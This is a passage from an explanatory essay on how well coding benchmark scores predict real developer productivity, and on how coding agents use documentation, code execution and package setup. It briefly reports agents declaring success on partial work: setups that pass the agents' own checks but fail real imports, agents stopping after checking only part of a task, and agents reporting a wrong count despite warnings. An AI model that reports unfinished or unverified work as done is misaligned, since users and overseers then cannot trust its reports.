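In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 243 programmers to work alone or with one of seven models, and gave each person 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. The 17 tasks included HumanEval problems, work with data tables and changes to existing code.

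People worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, whether they used autocomplete or chat. This is some of the best evidence that static scores are related to practical value. However, the time saved was not proportional to the difference in scores.

The design also made a relationship easier to find. Mozannar and colleagues chose models with clearly different scores, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-4o, so the result does not extend to models with nearly equal scores. Four fifths of the participants were students, and none could look anything up on the web.

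### Which models developers prefer

Developers' choices between models agree less well with static scores. *Copilot Arena* (2025) recorded which models' code suggestions developers preferred while they worked. It compared the resulting ranking with three static benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and found a correlation of 0.1 or less with most of them. The correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, was 0.62. Each comparison included at most ten models, so all of these figures are imprecise.

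*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared users' ratings of coding agents with results on seven agent benchmarks. The differences between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet in users' ratings correlated moderately with their differences on the benchmarks (0.66). For Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, the correlation was −0.11. Realistic tasks therefore did not guarantee that benchmark results would match users' ratings, although seven benchmarks are too few for either correlation to be reliable.

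Preferences are not a perfect measure of practical value either. In the *RealHumanEval* experiment, people accepted suggestions more often from models they found more helpful, but they did not necessarily perform better with those models.

Style can also affect which answers are preferred. *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024) compared models' results on a test that runs their code with GPT-4o's judgments of their answers to real questions. Several models did noticeably better on one than on the other, and those that returned correct code with no explanation did worse in the judgments. Because no person judged the answers, this is only indirect evidence of what developers want.

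### Higher scores and merged work

The most direct test of whether higher scores lead to more finished work involved SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects rather than standalone problems. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0 percent.

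*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub before, during and after the suspension. To allow for changes that affected everyone, Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.4 to 4.3), which was not statistically significant.

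Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result. After developers switched to the newer model, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Their weekly merged pull requests rose by 2.4 percent compared with developers who did not switch (interval −4.9 to 10.2 percent).

The merge rate was also close to its ceiling. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged about 93 percent of their pull requests within a week, so the rate could rise by only about seven points. A rise of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would cut the unmerged share by more than half. The results from the suspension therefore don't rule out a sizeable benefit, although the narrower interval for the upgrades leaves less room for one.

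Merging is also a loose check on quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, their authors merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have produced cleaner code or saved its user an hour of corrections without changing the merge rate.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models can already handle. If so, a benchmark of hard problems could rank the models correctly without predicting any difference in everyday work. A model that is better at difficult repairs might greatly help developers who regularly attempt them, but it would offer little benefit to those whose requests resemble `incr_list`.

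## Does the exclusion matter for agents that can read documentation and run code?

Leaving third-party libraries out of a benchmark matters less for a coding agent than for a model that writes code from memory. An agent that forgets an API can look it up, run its code, read the error and try again. But agents often miss errors that raise no exception, and a benchmark without third-party libraries doesn't test whether agents can find the right documentation or install the right packages.

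### One trip around the loop

A failure reported in *To See is Not to Master* shows how the loop could work. The library is ndonnx, which handles arrays of numbers much as NumPy does. The task is to divide one array by another and use a fallback value wherever the divisor is zero. These are the central lines of the answer from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, slightly shortened:

```python
quotient = ndonnx.divide(x, y)
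zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)
return ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)
```

The prompt correctly described `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)`, which picks from `a` where the condition is true and from `b` elsewhere. The model passed only the condition, perhaps because NumPy's `where` allows that. The program stopped at the second line with an error about the missing arguments `a` and `b`.

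The experiment allowed no second try, but an agent could continue:

1. It reads the message, which identifies the function and the missing arguments.
2. It checks the documentation and finds that `where` needs all three arguments.
3. It sees that `y == 0` is already the condition it wants, and changes the second line to `zero_denominator = (y == 0)`.
4. It runs the function on 6 divided by 2 and 5 divided by 0, and checks that the results are 3 and the fallback value.

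The error message makes this easy to fix. If the model had instead swapped the last two arguments in the final line, the code would have run without an error and returned the fallback value for every ordinary division. Only the fourth step would catch that mistake, and an agent can skip that step.

### What documentation adds

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries and 139 functions from pandas. Each task showed some code and its expected output, and the model had to supply the missing call. The table gives the average pass rates for pandas and for Ibis, one of the less common libraries.

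| | No documentation | Five pages found by search | Only the right page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 74% |
| pandas | 56% | 80% | 91% |
| Gap in points | 37 | 23 | 17 |

Documentation helped with both libraries and more than halved the gap between them. However, each correct page contained the example the researchers used to make the task, so these results are close to the best case.

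They also tried pages with a different example, for 133 functions in the Ivy library. The right page still raised the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 44 to 66 percent. Deleting the example raised it further, to 78 percent, because models tended to copy the example even when the task called for something else.

Some failures came from choosing between similar functions. Given the documentation pages for both `starts_with` and `ends_with` in the Polars library, a larger Qwen model picked the wrong one. None of the four models could correctly use a Polars function with eight parameters, even with its documentation page in the prompt.

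*To See is Not to Master* found smaller gains. Giving models the exact specification of every function a problem required raised DeepSeek-V3's pass@1 from 30 to 39 percent on numba-cuda problems and from 27 to 38 percent on ndonnx problems. Ordinary search would have supplied far fewer of these specifications, since the three search methods tested found only 4 to 23 percent of the required functions.

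Irrelevant documentation can also make a model's code worse. When a simple search added numba-cuda pages to HumanEval prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 85 to 59 percent. On one problem, a Llama model tried to use a graphics processor to check whether a dictionary's keys were in lower case. The search ran for every problem, whereas an agent can decide not to search, so this result doesn't show how access to documentation usually affects an agent.

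Models can also fall back on their training data. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries released after December 2023. When models at least attempted to follow the change, 43 percent of their answers ran if the prompt only summarised it, and 66 percent ran if the prompt also included the full documentation. Asking models to reason or check their work added about 11 percentage points. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and none could run its code and see the error.

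### What running the code adds

In *ZhuLong*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each part of the loop using PyAether, an API that models have rarely seen. PyAether is a Python interface to commercial chip-design software, and much of its behaviour is undocumented. The agent could search for functions, read their documentation and run code in the real software. Before the test, it had experimented with the functions and added what it learned to the documentation.

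| What DeepSeek-V4-Flash could use | Share of 158 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| memory only | 23.6% |
| documentation search | 32.3% |
| documentation search and running code | 75.3% |
| both, plus notes from earlier experiments | 78.5% |

The agent needed both search and the ability to run code, although the researchers conclude that running code was the main cause of the improvement. Removing only search from the full system lowered the score to 34.2 percent, and removing only the ability to run code lowered it to 37.3 percent. Trial and error can correct a call to a known function, but it is a slow way to discover an unfamiliar function's name.

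These scores come from a more lenient test than ordinary pass@1, because the agent could make up to three complete runs at each task. With one run, the full system solved 62.7 percent. Nearly nine in ten tasks came from API references or documentation examples, so the agent may often have found something close to the answer by searching.

The models still performed differently when they had tools. With the same full system, six models scored between 55.7 and 83.5 percent, and their order did not strictly follow public coding leaderboards. A general coding score was therefore an imperfect guide to which model would make the best agent for this library.

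The experiment had no comparable tasks in plain Python, so it can't show how much tools narrow the gap between library and standalone scores. Measuring that would require testing both kinds of task with and without tools. For example, if tools raised library scores from 40 to 80 percent and standalone scores from 80 to 90, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 10. If tools raised both scores by the same number of points, leaving libraries out would matter as much for agents as for models without tools.

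### Errors that don't announce themselves

An agent looks things up only after it detects a possible mistake. In 9 of the PyAether failures, the code ran without errors but did the wrong thing. One task required a particular library function for checking a list. The agent wrote its own version in plain Python instead. The agent's tests printed "All assertions passed", but the code failed the benchmark's tests.

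Even a visible error may not point to its cause. In another task, the agent passed an ordinary Python list to a function that selects shapes in a design. The call appeared to succeed, but the next call, which should have deleted the shapes, failed with a message that gave no reason. Over five more runs, the agent changed only its own test and never the list.

Documentation can cause silent errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a web service whose documentation gives a slightly wrong name for a search filter. The service ignores the unknown filter and returns a count that includes too many samples. In the study's tests, agents warned about such a result still reported the number in 64.4 percent of runs. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1 to 18.2 percent. The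 tests used web services rather than code libraries, but a library that ignores an unknown option would create the same risk.

When agents notice a failure, they seldom read documentation first. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 2,034 failures in 557 real coding sessions. The agents first responded by reading code in 31 percent of cases, repeating the same action in 20 percent and reading documentation in 5 percent. The documentation figure is probably too low, because the study counted reading documentation files in the project but not websites or the descriptions inside source code.

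Reading a library's code may also help an agent more than reading its documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions about well-known Python libraries, including 100 written to require documentation. Access to the code raised scores by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding documentation raised them by another 0.07. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions of code helped agents when the source was hidden, but not when they could read it. Most Python packages install at least some readable source code, so an agent can often open the function it is about to call. It can't do that with closed software such as the chip-design program.

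### Getting the library to run

An agent also has to install a library before experimenting with it, and the packages in a project may need incompatible versions of one another. *SetupX* (2026) gives the example of acme, a project with optional parts that use the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX. The versions have to match so closely that an agent failed to set up the project after several attempts.

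A partial setup can pass an agent's own checks or a benchmark's. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem. In one comparison, 90 percent of projects passed a check that looked for missing imports without running the code, but only 38 percent passed when a program imported the packages. In DeployBench, which tests whether agents can get research code running, 102 of 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped after checking only part of the task.

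Agents are quickly getting better at setup. *HerAgent* (2026) reports that the general coding agent OpenHands succeeded on 46.3 percent of the tasks in SetupBench. A specialised agent reached 70.4 percent with the same model and 90.7 percent with GPT-5.4. Research software remains harder to set up. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent and a rival both scored 34.4 percent on one measure of success, although the rival used about 20 times as much text. The researchers suggest that a few packages with compiled parts cause most of the remaining failures, and that more attempts alone won't fix them.

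A standalone benchmark tests none of this, however hard its problems are. A small library benchmark with everything preinstalled doesn't test it either.

### What developers report now

These are the nine coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues found in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of work | Reported for |
|---|---|---|---|
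| DeepSWE | 113 | new changes to 91 open-source projects | all three models |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | work at the command line | all three models |
| FrontierCode | 150 | changes to 36 projects, set by their maintainers | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierSWE | 34 | large technical tasks, such as performance tuning | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | questions about code, test writing and restructuring | GPT-6 Astra (questions only) |
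| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | issues from 42 projects in nine languages | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | issues with images or video, from 17 JavaScript libraries | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | changes to 41 projects | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | whole web applications | Gemini 4 Argon |

None of these benchmarks is a set of standalone functions. Developers now demonstrate their newest models on tasks that combine libraries, project context and tools. Such benchmarks don't isolate library skill, though, because an agent can fail for many other reasons.

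The list changes quickly. SWE-bench Verified, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent, was in a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents in June, but it is missing from the October list. Fable 5 also scored 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent on version 4.0, according to an OpenAI figure reported by InfoQ (2026). This suggests that the new version is much harder. Realistic benchmarks can therefore saturate too, and developers replace them when they do. The October list is also a snapshot, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents a model newer than any of the three.

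### Realistic tasks can still be poor measures

Even when a benchmark uses real projects, it can be unclear what its score measures. Berndt and colleagues found that seven of the eight benchmarks they could analyse report a pass rate, and five of those seven report nothing else. SWE-bench Pro is one of the benchmarks that don't state what they measure, so the researchers inferred "software development capability" from its makers' description of the tasks. But the tasks require an agent to change existing code so that it passes tests. They don't cover working out what a customer needs, reviewing a colleague's code or designing a new system, so the benchmark underrepresents software development as a whole.

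In addition to running tests, two of the benchmarks, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, use a language model to grade answers against written criteria, such as whether the code is easy to maintain. This covers more of the job than tests alone, but it requires evidence that the grades are accurate. Berndt and colleagues present their findings as possible threats to validity, not as proof that any benchmark is invalid. One researcher, with help from a language model, identified what each benchmark was meant to measure, so other readers might label some of them differently.

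#### Many tasks from few projects

Heavy reliance on a few projects can make a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. SWE-bench Multimodal averages 36 tasks per project, while DeepSWE averages 1.2. An agent that understands one project's structure will probably do well on many of its tasks, so those results are not independent. If each project supplies m of a benchmark's n tasks, and results within a project have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent tasks is:

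n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Assuming a correlation of 0.1, the 619 tasks in SWE-bench Multimodal give about as much information as 136 independent tasks, and DeepSWE's 113 give about as much as 110. SWE-bench Multimodal has more than five times as many tasks but gives only slightly more information about how an agent would do on a new project.

Small benchmarks give imprecise estimates of how often a model would succeed on similar tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent on the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a margin of error of up to 12 points either way. It scored 74.1 percent on DeepSWE, with a margin of up to 8 points.

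#### Weak tests and remembered code

Berndt and colleagues also cite studies of three other faults in benchmarks of this kind: tests too weak to validate a solution, issue descriptions that don't match the code change they should explain, and tasks that models saw during training. That last fault is hard to avoid with famous projects. In *Code-QA-Bench*, models scored between 0.56 and 0.68 without access to the code the questions were about. An agent could likewise do well on a Django task partly because it remembers Django's source code, an advantage it would not have with a company's private project.

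DeepSWE tried to reduce this problem by using newly written tasks instead of past changes. A model can't recall the solutions to these tasks, but it may still know the project.

### What a small test can still diagnose

Narrow tests are also useful for diagnosing agents. A small standalone test can measure whether an agent checks results that look fine, which is the habit that matters most for catching silent errors.

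For example, a tester could give an agent this function:

```python
def top_three(scores):
    scores.sort(reverse=True)
    return scores[:3]
```

The task is to print the three highest scores, followed by all the scores in their original order. If the agent calls `top_three(scores)` and then prints `scores`, the program runs but prints the second list in the wrong order, because `sort` has rearranged the original list. The agent might foresee this and copy the list first, or it might discover the problem by running the code and comparing the output with the request. It might also stop once the program runs, without checking the output.

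A record of the agent's actions would distinguish these cases. The first suggests that the agent understands the language, the second that it checks its work, and the third that it does neither reliably. A benchmark of whole projects would give the first two agents the same mark and fail the third without showing why. The tester can also write dozens of variations in an afternoon, using new names and different operations that change their input, to make memorised answers less useful. Running the same problems without tools would show how many of the agent's successes depend on running the code.
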